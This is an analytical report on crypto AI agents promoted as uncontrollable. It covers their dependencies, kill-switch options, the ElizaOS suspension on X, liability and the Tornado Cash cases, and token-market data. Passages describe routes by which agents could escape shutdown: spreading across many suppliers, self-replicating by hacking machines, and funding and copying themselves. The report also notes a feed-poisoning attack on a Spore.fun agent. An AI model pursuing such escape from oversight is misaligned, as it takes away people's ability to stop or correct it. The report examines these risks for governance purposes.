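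The blockchain is usually the most dependable item on the list, although Allen and colleagues note that some chains have had repeated outages. The game developer said that an agent whose whole logic sat in smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the entire network. A language model doesn't fit in a smart contract, so the blockchain protects an agent's payments and records but not the model that chooses its actions.

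The risks from these needs compound for an agent that nobody looks after. If each of the seven items other than the keys has a 95 percent chance of lasting a year without attention, independently of the rest, the chance that all seven last is 0.95^7, or 70 percent. Over three years it falls to 34 percent. If the agent had an equally reliable spare for each item and could switch to it without help, the one-year figure would rise to 98 percent. That figure is too optimistic, because a new law or a change in the market can remove a supplier and its rival together.

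### An agent whose rules nobody can change

*Internalising the Identity Primitive*, by Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University, shows how much can still stop an agent after its developer gives up the power to change its rules. The agent is a neural network with only 416 weights, and programs on Solana check every step it takes. The agent runs on a test network whose currency has no value. On 2 August 2026 the project irreversibly gave up its authority to change those programs, so neither the developer nor the operator can alter the rules.

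The agent still needs four things before it can take another step:

1. **Solana has to keep running.**
2. **The agent's account has to hold more than 0.01 SOL.** Each step costs 0.00001 SOL. One agent began a run of 168 steps with 0.012 SOL and ended with 0.01032 SOL, enough for 32 more.
3. **A computer outside the blockchain has to calculate the step and prove the result.** The operator runs this computer and also pays the network fees.
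4. **An approved key has to sign the data that the agent receives about its surroundings.** The operator holds this key.

The operator can stop the agent by turning off a computer or withholding a signature. In the longest timed run, which lasted 2.36 days, the operator's side of the system had to resume twice.

The second condition gives the operator less power than it seems to. The operator supplied the money, but no key can withdraw it, because only the fixed charge for each step reduces the balance. When a disposable agent's account fell below the minimum, Solana rejected its next step. But anyone can add money to such an account, so admirers of a harmful agent could keep it funded for as long as they liked.

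Fixed rules can also make an agent more fragile. The rules specify one key for signing the data and provide no way to replace it, so if the operator lost that key, nobody could restart the agent. A thief who copied the agent's private key would have permanent power over the agent, because the rules don't allow it to be moved to a new key.

Suzuki discusses several possible additions to the agent. If it could earn and spend money, it would no longer depend on whoever funds it. A TEE, or a key divided among several computers, could remove the third condition from the operator's control, and a committee of signers could do the same for the fourth. The agent could also be allowed to produce children with keys derived from its own. Suzuki warns that these additions, each of which could pass for an ordinary engineering improvement, would together produce an agent that funds and copies itself and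 that no single operator could halt.

Suzuki therefore calls the agent's present dependencies "load-bearing for safety" and wants a system that lets a group vote to pause the agent to be in place before anyone enables it to both earn and reproduce. Nobody has built that voting system yet. The warning is unusual because the agent's developer is arguing to keep some of its limitations.

### X suspends the ElizaOS accounts

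In the best-documented case of a supplier using its power, X suspended dozens of crypto-related accounts in June 2025, including those of Pump.fun and ElizaOS. When The Defiant covered the suspensions in *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun's*, it could not establish the reason, and X did not answer its questions.

In August, Eliza Labs and its founder, Shaw Walters, sued X, alleging it had suspended their accounts without warning or legitimate justification, The Block reported. They said X had demanded $600,000 a year for an enterprise licence when Eliza Labs was already paying it over $20,000 a year in fees. According to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*, they also alleged X had asked for technical documents on the pretext of restoring the accounts, then used them to build competing features.

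X's terms of service also specify where users can sue, so in October a California judge moved the case to Texas, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). Two months later both sides agreed to drop their claims, as MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025) reports. The Texas court then dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, which means Eliza Labs cannot bring them again. Eliza Labs had asked for the dismissal, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025), so the case did not settle whether the allegations were true.

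X restored the accounts at the end of December, after about six months. "We almost died," Walters wrote, according to MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025), an article reposted on the crypto exchange's site. The company kept developing its software and replaced its token during the ban. Traders pushed the token up by more than 150 percent within a day of the accounts' return. The software had not suddenly improved, so the rise suggests that much of the token's price depended on an audience that X could take away.

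Eliza Labs also had people who could negotiate, hire lawyers and wait. An agent with no company or person behind it would have had nobody to file the lawsuit.

The published reports cover the accounts of Walters and his company. They don't give the number of other people's ElizaOS agents that lost their accounts, or show whether those agents kept running out of public view.

### Agents whose teams leave

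The clearest documented case of a team abandoning a crypto AI project involves a token rather than an agent. Walters gave up the ElizaOS token in August 2026 but kept the software, and The Block quotes him as saying, "We're still gonna be here in 10 years". The software has outlasted the token's foundation, but it still has its team.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many launched agents are still active. The figure of more than 44,000 agent projects on Virtuals counts launches. Partial counts exist for the offspring of Spore.fun's original agent and of Fortune Cat, the agent on Conway Cloud, and all the offspring counted were dead. Neither family is typical. Spore.fun's rules were supposed to end unsuccessful agents, and Fortune Cat's count comes from a post published in an agent's name.

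Counting the agents that have stopped would be difficult. An agent's wallet and token stay on the blockchain after its program stops, so people can keep trading the token of an agent that no longer runs. An account on X may stop posting because of a suspension or a filter, even if its agent is still running, and a person can keep posting from the account after the model is switched off.

Confirming that an agent has gone for good is just as hard. A developer at a decentralised cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that proving an agent will never start up again is technically very difficult. Anyone who has kept its code, memory and keys may be able to restart it. A "dead" agent in these counts may therefore just be one that nobody is currently running.

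There is also no well-documented case of an agent outliving its team. The supposedly abandoned agent sami was running on an allowance from its researchers. A neglected agent would usually stop without anyone deciding to end it, for example when a prepaid balance ran out or a model company retired the model it used. The operator might not notice for weeks.

### The kill-switch dilemma

Whoever controls an agent's kill switch has the power that promoters say no human has, but without a switch, a faulty agent may keep running. Hu and colleagues treat this as the central governance problem of agents on tamper-resistant infrastructure, because the protection against dishonest operators also prevents honest ones from fixing mistakes.

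The problem has already come up on a small scale. The creator of a blockchain social app said that agents there publish material that breaks the community's norms and that nobody can delete. The cloud developer said it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside a TEE unless somebody builds one in from the start.

Three of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed said that people can disable an agent by cutting off its supporting services. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that deployers cannot shut down agents on this infrastructure. TEE_HEE had no kill switch, but its makers could unplug the machine.

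These improvised switches are poor substitutes for a planned one. Cutting power to a TEE may destroy the only copy of a wallet key, and without the key no one can access the money that other people entrusted to the agent. A trading agent that loses access to its model halfway through a series of trades may leave the rest undone.

The people who control these switches may also know little about the agent. A model company can see the text sent to its model, and a stablecoin issuer can see transfers, but the host of a TEE isn't supposed to see inside it. Somebody has to notice the harm, work out which companies the agent uses and persuade one of them to act. Even a supplier that can close an account immediately may take weeks to decide to do so.

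A fixed rule can end an agent without giving a person the switch, as Spore.fun's did when a token's value stayed low for two weeks. But the rule responds only to what it measures. In one attack on Spore.fun, people filled an agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own, which a rule about token prices would not detect. Anyone who can keep the price down for long enough can also use such a rule to end an agent that is working properly.

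A group could have the power to stop an agent instead. Interviewees suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, or a group that could freeze an agent by signing together. If any four of seven members can pause an agent, four dishonest members can stop it while it is working properly. If four members are unreachable, the other three cannot stop it when it malfunctions.

If a group can switch an agent off, its promoter cannot accurately call it unstoppable, but the agent can still meet Hu and Rong's 2026 definition of sovereignty, which rules out only the power of one party acting alone.

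Other safeguards limit the damage without shutting the agent down. Allen and colleagues propose spending caps, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They prefer these measures to relying on reputation, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and nobody notices a fault for a week, it can lose no more than $700, but a spending cap does not stop it from posting abuse.

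The dilemma is also less severe if the switch can stop an agent but not steer it. Many users want assurance that the developer can't take the agent's money or secretly write its posts, and a switch that only halts the program doesn't allow either. Suzuki's operator has roughly this power over the money and can halt the agent but not withdraw its balance. Someone with the switch could still sell the agent's token, stop the agent and buy the token back at a lower price. A publicly announced delay before each shutdown would make that harder but would leave a harmful agent running longer.

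### Agents spread over many suppliers

So far, each company or person able to cut off something the agent needed has been able to stop it, because the agent had only one supplier for each thing it needed. Allen and colleagues leave open the research question of how anyone would find and shut down an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls.

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for such an agent already exist. Under a blockchain's own rules, nobody can disable a crypto wallet, and some cloud services accept cryptocurrency. Programs can rent servers, install software on them, and test and update their own code. Hyperdimensional goes further and describes hypothetical groups of agents that would be "extremely difficult to dismantle" because they use several companies' models and dozens of cloud providers. If one company closed the agents' accounts, it would remove only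 part of the group.

A court can order a hosting company to turn off the server an agent runs on. On a podcast summarised in Bankless' *Crypto’s Not Made for Humans—It’s for AI* (2026), the crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi said that nobody can enforce the law against a self-sovereign agent, because nobody can put it in jail. He concluded that crime is what such an agent can do that is hard for a human. But his argument applies only to an agent that no longer needs a hosting company or any other supplier within a court's reach.

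An agent that could copy itself to new machines without help would come closer to that condition. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an open-weight model that, from a single prompt and without human help, spread through a chain of four machines on three continents. Three months later, in August 2026, Allen and colleagues wrote that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", but this result had already shown otherwise.

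The best models' success rate in these tests rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The models broke into the machines instead of renting them, so they didn't need to earn money, own a wallet or pass the identity checks that had been an obstacle in the tests Allen and colleagues cite.

The researchers chose vulnerable machines for the tests, so 81 percent is not the rate to expect against well-defended computers. Models that run only on a company's servers had no access to their own weights, so they could not copy themselves and instead installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model. An agent that escaped this way would leave the more capable model behind, and the company running that model could still switch it off.

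Making a copy is also easier than keeping it running. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate skills they would need to spread across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from the third quarter of 2025, when models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

Success rates on AISI's tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. That judgment predates the experiment across three continents and is weak evidence of what models can now copy. But the experiment doesn't show how long a copy would last once a machine's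 owner started looking for it.

Full escape, in which an AI keeps running beyond its developer's control, had not happened as of October 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes it from breaking out of a test environment and from breaking into someone else's computers, both of which OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

No crypto agent is known to have spread this way, and Spore.fun's agents and their children all depended on one company's network. A family of agents persists, by Qu and colleagues' test, if new copies appear faster than people can remove them. The 2026 evidence suggests that new copies can appear faster than Allen and colleagues assumed. Nobody has measured how fast active defenders can remove them.

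If an agent did spread through stolen machines, most of the eight dependencies would no longer help stop it. It wouldn't be paying a hosting company, and nobody could recall an open-weight model it had already copied. Freezing its stablecoins wouldn't matter if it didn't need to buy anything. Defenders would have to find the infected machines, clean them and fix the weaknesses that let the agent in, as they do with a computer worm.

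## Who answers for an agent that nobody claims to control

Some researchers argue that when a sovereign agent causes a loss, the victim has no responsible owner to pursue for compensation, because nobody directs the agent once it is running, it isn't a legal person, and it operates across borders. This argument is weak for the agents that crypto projects have launched so far, because people set them up, kept them running and often collected money from them.

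### The case that nobody is responsible

Hu, Rong and Tay (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, gave four reasons why ordinary law fails to govern these agents. Hu and colleagues summarise them:

1. **Territory.** The agent operates on a worldwide network, so no single country's laws fully apply.
2. **Technology.** Its design resists outside control.
3. **Enforcement.** Regulators may find and punish the people who launched the agent and still be unable to stop it.
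4. **Accountability.** The agent is not a person in law, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime.

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish two problems that this list doesn't separate. In an "accountability gap", nobody can identify a responsible person. In an "incapacitation gap", the responsible person is known but can't change or stop the system.

A victim has no one to pursue only when there is an accountability gap. Someone who rolls a boulder down a hill can't call it back, but may still be to blame for what it hits. For the second and third reasons, punishing an agent's makers might not end the harm, but the makers can still be responsible for it.

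In *Sovereign Agents*, from February 2026, Hu and Rong argue that responsibility is spread across the layers of infrastructure that an agent runs on. Cable companies carry traffic without judging its content. Validators process every valid transaction, whatever its purpose. The owner of a machine with a TEE can't see what the protected program is doing. The agent can't bear responsibility either. Hu and Rong compare this to the "problem of many hands", the political theorist Dennis Thompson's term for harm that many people contribute to but for which none individually meets the usual conditions for blame.

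This account is convincing about the cable company, but it puts only the agent in the top layer and leaves out the person who wrote its instructions, funded its wallet and started it. That person is like someone who makes a fraudulent phone call and is responsible for it, even though the telephone company isn't.

### The three premises

Hu and Rong write that the deployers of Spore.fun, their main example, could not terminate its agents, but their own 2025 study of the project says the developers could. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* also describes sovereign agents as impossible for anyone to stop, but adds that the person an agent works for holds the owner keys, sets its objective and takes the surplus. That person is directing the agent, even if they never choose any of its posts or trades.

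An agent is not a legal person, so the law normally turns to the people behind the software. Qu and colleagues write that liability typically falls on developers, deployers or operators. They cite a 2025 case in Florida in which a federal judge let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The judge only declined to dismiss the case and did not find the developers liable. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents holds organisations legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026).

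Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that a court could fine them or order them to carry insurance. They warn that people could use this to avoid liability themselves. Suppose Magpie, the joke-telling agent, promotes a fraudulent token and its followers lose $500,000. Magpie's wallet holds $2,000, while its operator has earned $30,000 in fees from trading in Magpie's own memecoin. If only Magpie were liable, the followers could recover at most $2,000 and the operator would keep the fees. Qu and colleagues therefore want courts to be able to seize an agent's funds while people who enable or profit from it remain liable for the rest.

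A foundation or company can also own an agent's assets, as Truth Collective does for Truth Terminal. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal for an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. This structure would give victims someone to sue, but Hu and Rong point out that punishing the owners might not stop the agent.

An agent's operator lives somewhere, and a court there can order the operator to pay even if the agent runs on servers abroad. Activity can still move to escape a law. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, much of it moved to other countries.

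Anonymity is a bigger obstacle than geography. The creator of the GOAT token remains unknown, and the overseer of aixbt goes by 0rxbt. Courts have tried serving legal papers on anonymous blockchain users by sending them NFTs, but Hu and Rong note that this still leaves the users unidentified. A hidden operator still exists, though, and an investigator may eventually find them.

### People who can be identified

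Several people may have contributed to the same harm. The table gives examples of links a claimant could investigate, each with a likely defence. Being listed does not mean that a person broke the law.

| Role | Example | Link to the agent | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Andy Ayrey, for Truth Terminal | Chose the training text and could halt the program | The model wrote the words |
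| Token issuer | Shaw Walters, for ai16z | Launched the fund whose tokens people bought | Buyers knew they were speculating |
| Host | Phala, for Spore.fun | Supplied the machines | A host can't see inside a TEE |
| Promoter | The team behind ai16z's website | Told buyers what the agents did | The text described a plan |
| Fee collector | The creator of a token on Virtuals | Receives 0.7 percent of each trade on the curve | Taking a fee doesn't mean controlling the agent |

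One person can fill several of these roles, which weakens their defences. A host with no other connection to an agent can plausibly plead ignorance, but one that also designed it, as Phala's side did with Spore.fun, knows what the agent was built to do.

A developer at a blockchain risk research organisation told Hu and colleagues that someone else had launched the coin linked to the team's agent. "We control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does," the developer said, apparently using "liveliness" to mean the power to keep the agent running. This is one developer's reading of the law, but it places responsibility with the people who could prevent further harm.

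If responsibility depended only on being able to stop an agent, developers could escape it by locking themselves out before anything went wrong. Qu and colleagues' proposal would remove much of the incentive to do this, because people who had enabled the agent would stay liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards.

### Users and money transmitters

US law distinguishes people who spend their own cryptocurrency from businesses that move it for others. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, set out this distinction in 2013 guidance. Allen and colleagues explain that "users" include ordinary holders and miners who spend what they have mined. "Exchangers" are businesses that swap virtual currency for money or other virtual currency, while "administrators" issue a currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Only exchangers and administrators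 count as money transmitters, which have to register and guard against money laundering.

Magpie's operator looks like a user if Magpie pays for its server with its own SOL, but much more like a money transmitter if Magpie starts taking SOL from some followers and passing it to others for a 1 percent fee. This is true whether a person, a simple script or a language model picks the recipient. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* similarly argues that although software may carry out a transaction, the legal principal is still a person or an institution.

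The distinction is harder to apply when the money is in a smart contract and nobody has custody of it. Prosecutors and courts have faced that problem with Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that pools deposits so that outsiders can't easily match senders with recipients.

### What the Tornado Cash cases decided

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a cofounder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate US sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025).

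Prosecutors described conduct more serious than the missing paperwork that the offence's name suggests. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm had knowingly run a business that transmitted more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, by yyctrader, reports that Storm's lawyers argued the work was lawful because Tornado Cash never had custody of users' money, while prosecutors said Storm had profited from laundering.

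The case is unfinished. Storm asked the judge for an acquittal in September 2025, and the two sides argued the motion in April 2026, but no ruling had been reported by November 2026. In August 2026 the judge set a retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Those charges carry a maximum of 40 years in prison. Storm also awaits sentencing on the existing conviction, which carries a maximum of five years according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm.

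A Dutch trial court had already sentenced another founder, Alexey Pertsev, in 2024 to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Tornado Cash's contracts kept running, and Hu and Rong treat this as the standard example of an incapacitation gap.

The US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, but in November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can alter are not "property" that the Treasury can sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The argument that nobody controls the code helped to free the contracts from sanctions, but it did not prevent Storm's conviction.

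None of these decisions makes it a crime to write code. The New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run a business, and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The DeFi Education Fund warned the judge that if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. That warning goes further than the charge, because prosecutors accused Storm of knowing about the criminal money. But developers can reasonably worry about how much knowledge is enough for a conviction, since anyone who maintains a popular payment tool will eventually hear that criminals use it.

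Justice Department policy offers developers some reassurance. Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* reports that prosecutors will no longer bring cases over missing licences for digital assets unless the defendant knew a licence was required and deliberately operated without one. They may still charge people who transmit money they know is linked to crime. The official who announced the policy said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should not be held responsible for others' misuse. A later administration could reverse this policy more easily than a law. The House of Representatives passed a broader crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025, and in February 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to protect developers.

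By this reasoning, the developers of ElizaOS face less legal risk than someone who uses it to run an agent. They publish general-purpose software and may never hear of most of the people who run agents with it. An operator who learns that an agent is passing on stolen money, keeps it running and collects a fee on each transfer is doing something much closer to what prosecutors accused Storm of.

Tornado Cash is also a poor model for how an agent would survive its maker's arrest. Its contracts run without rented servers or model calls, but an ordinary agent needs both and would stop once nobody paid for them. Hu and Rong cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced even Tornado Cash's transaction volume while they were in force, because other companies complied with them.

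### The lawsuit over ai16z

In the April 2026 class action against Walters and others over the ai16z token, the plaintiff alleged that people had controlled the fund all along, although it was sold as AI-managed. This reversed the argument that nobody controls such agents. Eliza Labs' earlier suit over its suspended X accounts did not raise the question of whether people were in control.

The settlement left the allegation undecided, and the project's records partly support both sides. The developers had said publicly early on that autonomous trading was still to come. Those statements could have helped Walters argue that nobody had hidden the truth, but they would also have confirmed that the AI was not yet managing the fund, despite what the website said.

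### A sales claim and a legal defence

Saying that nobody controls an agent helps sell its token because buyers fear that insiders will take the money. The developer who accepted responsibility for keeping an agent alive also told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Dumping means selling a large holding at once, which crashes the price.

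P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* quotes promoters of Navir, an agent with a token called $REX, who describe it as software that is not "hosted, owned, or controlled by any single entity". That description would still be true if several people controlled it together. The quoted passage also links to the website of Moloch Research, an obvious place for an investigator to start.

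An operator whose agent had lost people's money could repeat its advertising claims in court as a defense, arguing that the agent acted on its own and that nobody could have intervened. If that were true, it might help against a claim that the operator should have stopped the agent sooner. It would be much weaker against a claim that the operator was careless to release an agent nobody could correct, and the advertisements would show that the lack of control was deliberate.

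An operator who falsely claimed to have no control over an agent would be worse off than if they had never made the claim. Evidence of a spare key or a hidden log-in would defeat that defence and give token buyers grounds to say that the advertising had misled them.

The claim that nobody controls an agent can also affect whether its token counts as a security. Securities issuers face stricter disclosure rules. Under a 1946 US Supreme Court test, an investment contract, which is one type of security, involves an expectation of profit from the efforts of others. A promoter can argue that an agent without managers has nobody whose efforts buyers could rely on. That argument is hard to make if the promoter also tells buyers that the team is improving the agent every week.

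Emergencies make the conflict harder to avoid. After the theft from aixbt, its team replaced the keys. Token holders would want that, but it is also good evidence that people were in control.

An agent could avoid these contradictions if an anonymous person released it, kept no keys and took no fees, and the agent covered its own costs while running on many hosts. Hyperdimensional predicts that agents without human owners will eventually exist. Victims of such an agent might have nobody to sue, and their best hope of compensation would be a court order freezing any stablecoins in its wallet.

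## Does the money show demand for AI that cannot be shut down?

In early January 2025, the tokens connected with AI agents were worth somewhere between $10 billion and $20 billion on paper. Promoters had sold many of them with the claim that nobody controlled the agent, so the total can look like evidence of a public appetite for AI beyond human control. The argument has three steps:

1. People put large sums of money into these tokens.
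2. They did so because promoters said the agents were beyond anyone's control.
3. Many people therefore want AI that cannot be shut down.

People spent real money on the tokens, but market value is a poor guide to how much. There is little evidence about why they bought them, and much of it points to ordinary speculation. Even a buyer who wanted an agent its developer couldn't control may not have wanted one that nobody could stop.

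### What the tokens were worth

The *2024 Annual Crypto Industry Report*, by the price tracker CoinGecko, puts the total value of agent tokens at $4.8 billion at the start of October 2024 and $15.5 billion at the end of December. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* reports a peak of about $20 billion on 6 January 2025. Within about a week, the total had fallen to $11.3 billion by Blockworks' count, or $12.55 billion according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025). Bitcoin's price hardly moved that week, so the fall was not part of a crash across the whole crypto market.

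DL News' *AI agent tokens drop 50% in weeks* puts the peak at only $10 billion. Counts differ this much partly because trackers disagree about what an agent token is. CoinGecko calls it debatable whether Fartcoin is one. ForkLog used a list headed by FET, a token worth just over $3 billion that belongs to a merged group of older AI projects. ForkLog also points out that agent tokens and AI-themed memecoins overlap. The ai16z token was on both lists, so adding the two totals counts it twice.

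Trackers may also differ on whether to count tokens that exist but aren't yet in circulation. BTC Markets, a crypto exchange, noticed that the tracker Cookie.fun valued the agent and infrastructure tokens it listed at over $16 billion, when those in circulation seemed to be worth less than $10 billion. If a project has created a billion tokens but released only 300 million, a price of $2 gives a value of $2 billion counting every token, or $600 million counting only those released.

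By 2026 the total market value of AI agent coins was around $3 billion. CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap* gives $2.79 billion, and *Førende AI Agents-coins efter markedsværdi*, a Danish version of the page from a different day, gives $3.12 billion. The top coin on both lists is the token of Venice, a service that offers people private access to AI models. It made up 26 percent of the $3.12 billion. Private AI for people is a different product from an agent that nobody controls, so even the smaller total includes money that has little to do with demand for AI that cannot be shut down.

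### What a market value measures

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, not the amount people have paid for them. For example, when a Pump.fun token graduates at a market value of about $69,000, its buyers have put in only about $14,000 worth of SOL.

The gap between a token's market value and the money in its trading pool widens as the price rises. If a token traded only in its pool, it could reach a market value of $1 billion with only about $1.7 million worth of SOL there. Tokens of that size also trade on large exchanges, so more money is available to buy them. But if all the holders tried to sell, they would still receive far less than $1 billion in total.

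Market value can also understate what people have spent. If a newcomer pays $1,000 for tokens and an earlier buyer then sells enough to take $1,000 out, the pool holds the same amount of SOL as before. After months of such trades, buyers may have spent much more in total than the token's highest market value, and most of that money will have gone to other traders.

The first step of the argument is loosely true. Thousands of people bought these tokens and some spent a great deal, but you can't tell how much they spent from a headline about a $15 billion market.

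### Memecoins with no AI

Agent tokens rose during a boom in memecoins of every kind. CoinGecko's *2025 State of Memecoins Report* (2025) says the total value of memecoins reached a record $150.6 billion in December 2024. Dog-themed coins were the largest category, even without Dogecoin, the oldest and biggest memecoin. In November 2025, after a long slump, Dogecoin alone was still worth about $22 billion, more than the peak value of all agent tokens in any of these counts. People can buy a themed coin without wanting the thing it is named after, so the value of agent tokens does not by itself show demand for autonomous agents.

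The later fall also coincided with a wider decline in crypto. Bloomberg's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025) describes small speculators abandoning risky tokens in general, and CoinGecko's *2026 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* (2026) describes a third consecutive quarterly decline for the whole market.

| | Earlier value | Later value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent tokens | $15.5 billion, end of 2024 | $2.79 billion, 2026 | −82% |
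| All memecoins | $150.6 billion, December 2024 | $47.2 billion, November 2025 | −69% |
| Index of 50 small and mid-sized tokens | Start of 2025 | Early December 2025 | Nearly −70% |
| All crypto | $3.4 trillion, end of 2024 | $2.1 trillion, end of June 2026 | −38% |

The table shows that agent tokens behaved much like other speculative tokens, but it can't show whether they did worse than memecoins over the same period because the dates don't match exactly. If a large group of buyers had wanted AI independence for its own sake, some should have held their tokens or bought more as prices fell. Perhaps some did, but not enough to keep agent tokens from losing about four fifths of their value.

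Token prices suggest that traders were excited about agents in particular, rather than AI in general. In the last quarter of 2024, VIRTUAL, the currency of Virtuals Protocol, gained 7,649 percent, while three other large AI tokens gained between 6 and 10 percent and a fourth, FET, lost 17 percent. But Virtuals Protocol is a launch platform whose owners have repeatedly changed its rules, so VIRTUAL's gain is weak evidence of demand for agents that nobody controls.

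Attention also held up better than prices, and people were still reading about AI agents after most of the money had gone. Crowdfund Insider's *Meme Coins and AI Capture Growing Crypto Narrative Interest in 2025* reports that agents drew 1.17 percent of visits to CoinGecko's category pages in 2024 and 5.03 percent in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 their share was 2.2 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for memecoins. Some visitors may have been checking their losses, so these visits don't all necessarily reflect new interest.

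### Buyers, holders and profits

A high total doesn't show that many people were buying. BlockEden.xyz (2026), the blog of a company that sells blockchain services, reports a peak of 181,000 active wallets on Virtuals, and says that people were creating 1,300 new agents a day at the peak but fewer than ten a day throughout February 2026. These figures may be unreliable, because the post is dated March but quotes April figures, and it places the peak of agent tokens in late 2025, nearly a year later than contemporary reports do.

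One person can open hundreds of wallets, as some x402 operators seem to have done, so 181,000 wallets could belong to 100,000 people or far fewer. If the decline in new agents is real, it suggests that people were launching them at least partly for the money, since the fall in token prices reduced the reward for launching an agent but didn't make one harder to run.

The concentration of holdings is hard to measure for the same reason. The ledger shows how many tokens each wallet holds but not who owns the wallet. CoinGecko describes "bundling", in which insiders buy a new token from many wallets at once to look like many separate buyers. If the ledger shows 500 holders, one person might own 400 of those wallets. Some concentration was public. Truth Terminal's wallet at one point held half of all SCOOP, and Spore.fun's rules gave each agent a tenth of its own token.

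Market totals don't show who profited. Snipers and other early buyers had the advantage. DL News reported within weeks of the peak that most agent tokens had fallen to zero, so anyone who bought one of those late and held it lost nearly everything. These losses don't show why people bought, because a believer in free AI and a gambler who sold too late look the same on the ledger.

### Five reasons to buy

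A buyer may have wanted to resell at a profit, to have fun, to be protected from a dishonest founder, to escape censorship or to help an AI become independent. Most buyers probably had several of these motives, and each would lead to different behaviour.

Speculators only need to expect that someone else will pay more. They may repeat the claim that an agent is sovereign to attract the next buyer, without believing it or wanting it to be true. Spore.fun's snipers, for instance, bought before the new agents had done anything. Blockworks observed at the time that the value of agents rested on "promised — rather than current — utility".

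People who buy for entertainment don't expect their money back. A manager at a crypto finance company told Hu and colleagues that experienced crypto users treat the money they put into an agent as a game token and "don't really care if they lose it". The founder of a hardware network said agents needed something like the power levels in the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, so that fans could compare them. An agent that seems to have escaped its maker is a better character in such a game. Fans can enjoy that story without wanting it to be true, as people enjoy films about escaped robots.

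Buyers have a practical reason to want protection from founders, because the market is full of fraud. CoinGecko describes founders who promise on a livestream never to sell and then sell anyway. In one case, a teenager sold his holdings of his own token, QUANT, during a livestream while mocking the people who had bought it. If a program holds the founder's tokens and the founder cannot reach the key, buyers no longer have to trust that promise. But a conventional smart contract can also lock up tokens, so buyers don't need an AI for this protection.

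Some people want a service that no company or government can block. Allen and colleagues accept that public blockchains can help provide this for payments. People whose banks refuse to serve them have good reason to value that. But buyers of agent tokens also depended on a company's goodwill, as shown when ElizaOS's token jumped after X restored the project's accounts.

Finally, some people think an AI should be free of its makers. The creator of a blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues that agents and their owners should be separated, and that ownership should be revocable so that agents can evolve. Marc Andreessen's "FREE Truth Terminal" post and his $50,000 gift may reflect this view too, though he may just have found the bot funny. A gift is better evidence of this motive than a token purchase, because the giver has nothing to resell.

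Only the last of these five motives clearly involves wanting AI to be independent. Promoters presumably kept using words such as "sovereign" because they helped sales, but those words could have attracted buyers with any of the motives.

### What buyers did when people turned out to be in control

GOAT and ai16z both rose after it became public that people were in charge, which suggests that buyers were not paying for freedom from human control. Andy Ayrey wrote publicly on 21 October 2024 that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet, and GOAT was trading higher within four days. On 30 October, Protos reported that people were making ai16z's trades and that a human held its keys. The total value of the fund's tokens had just peaked at $96.6 million, and by 2 January 2025 it was more than $2.6 billion.

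These cases are inconclusive. Many buyers may never have seen the disclosures, and others may have believed that autonomy was coming soon, as the ai16z developers had promised. All agent tokens were also rising at the time. But both tokens did climb despite the disclosures.

GOAT's price fell sharply when somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing Truth Terminal's posts. Some holders evidently did care whether the AI was genuine, or thought that other holders would. But they were concerned about who wrote the posts, and an AI can write all of its own posts on a computer that its owner can switch off.

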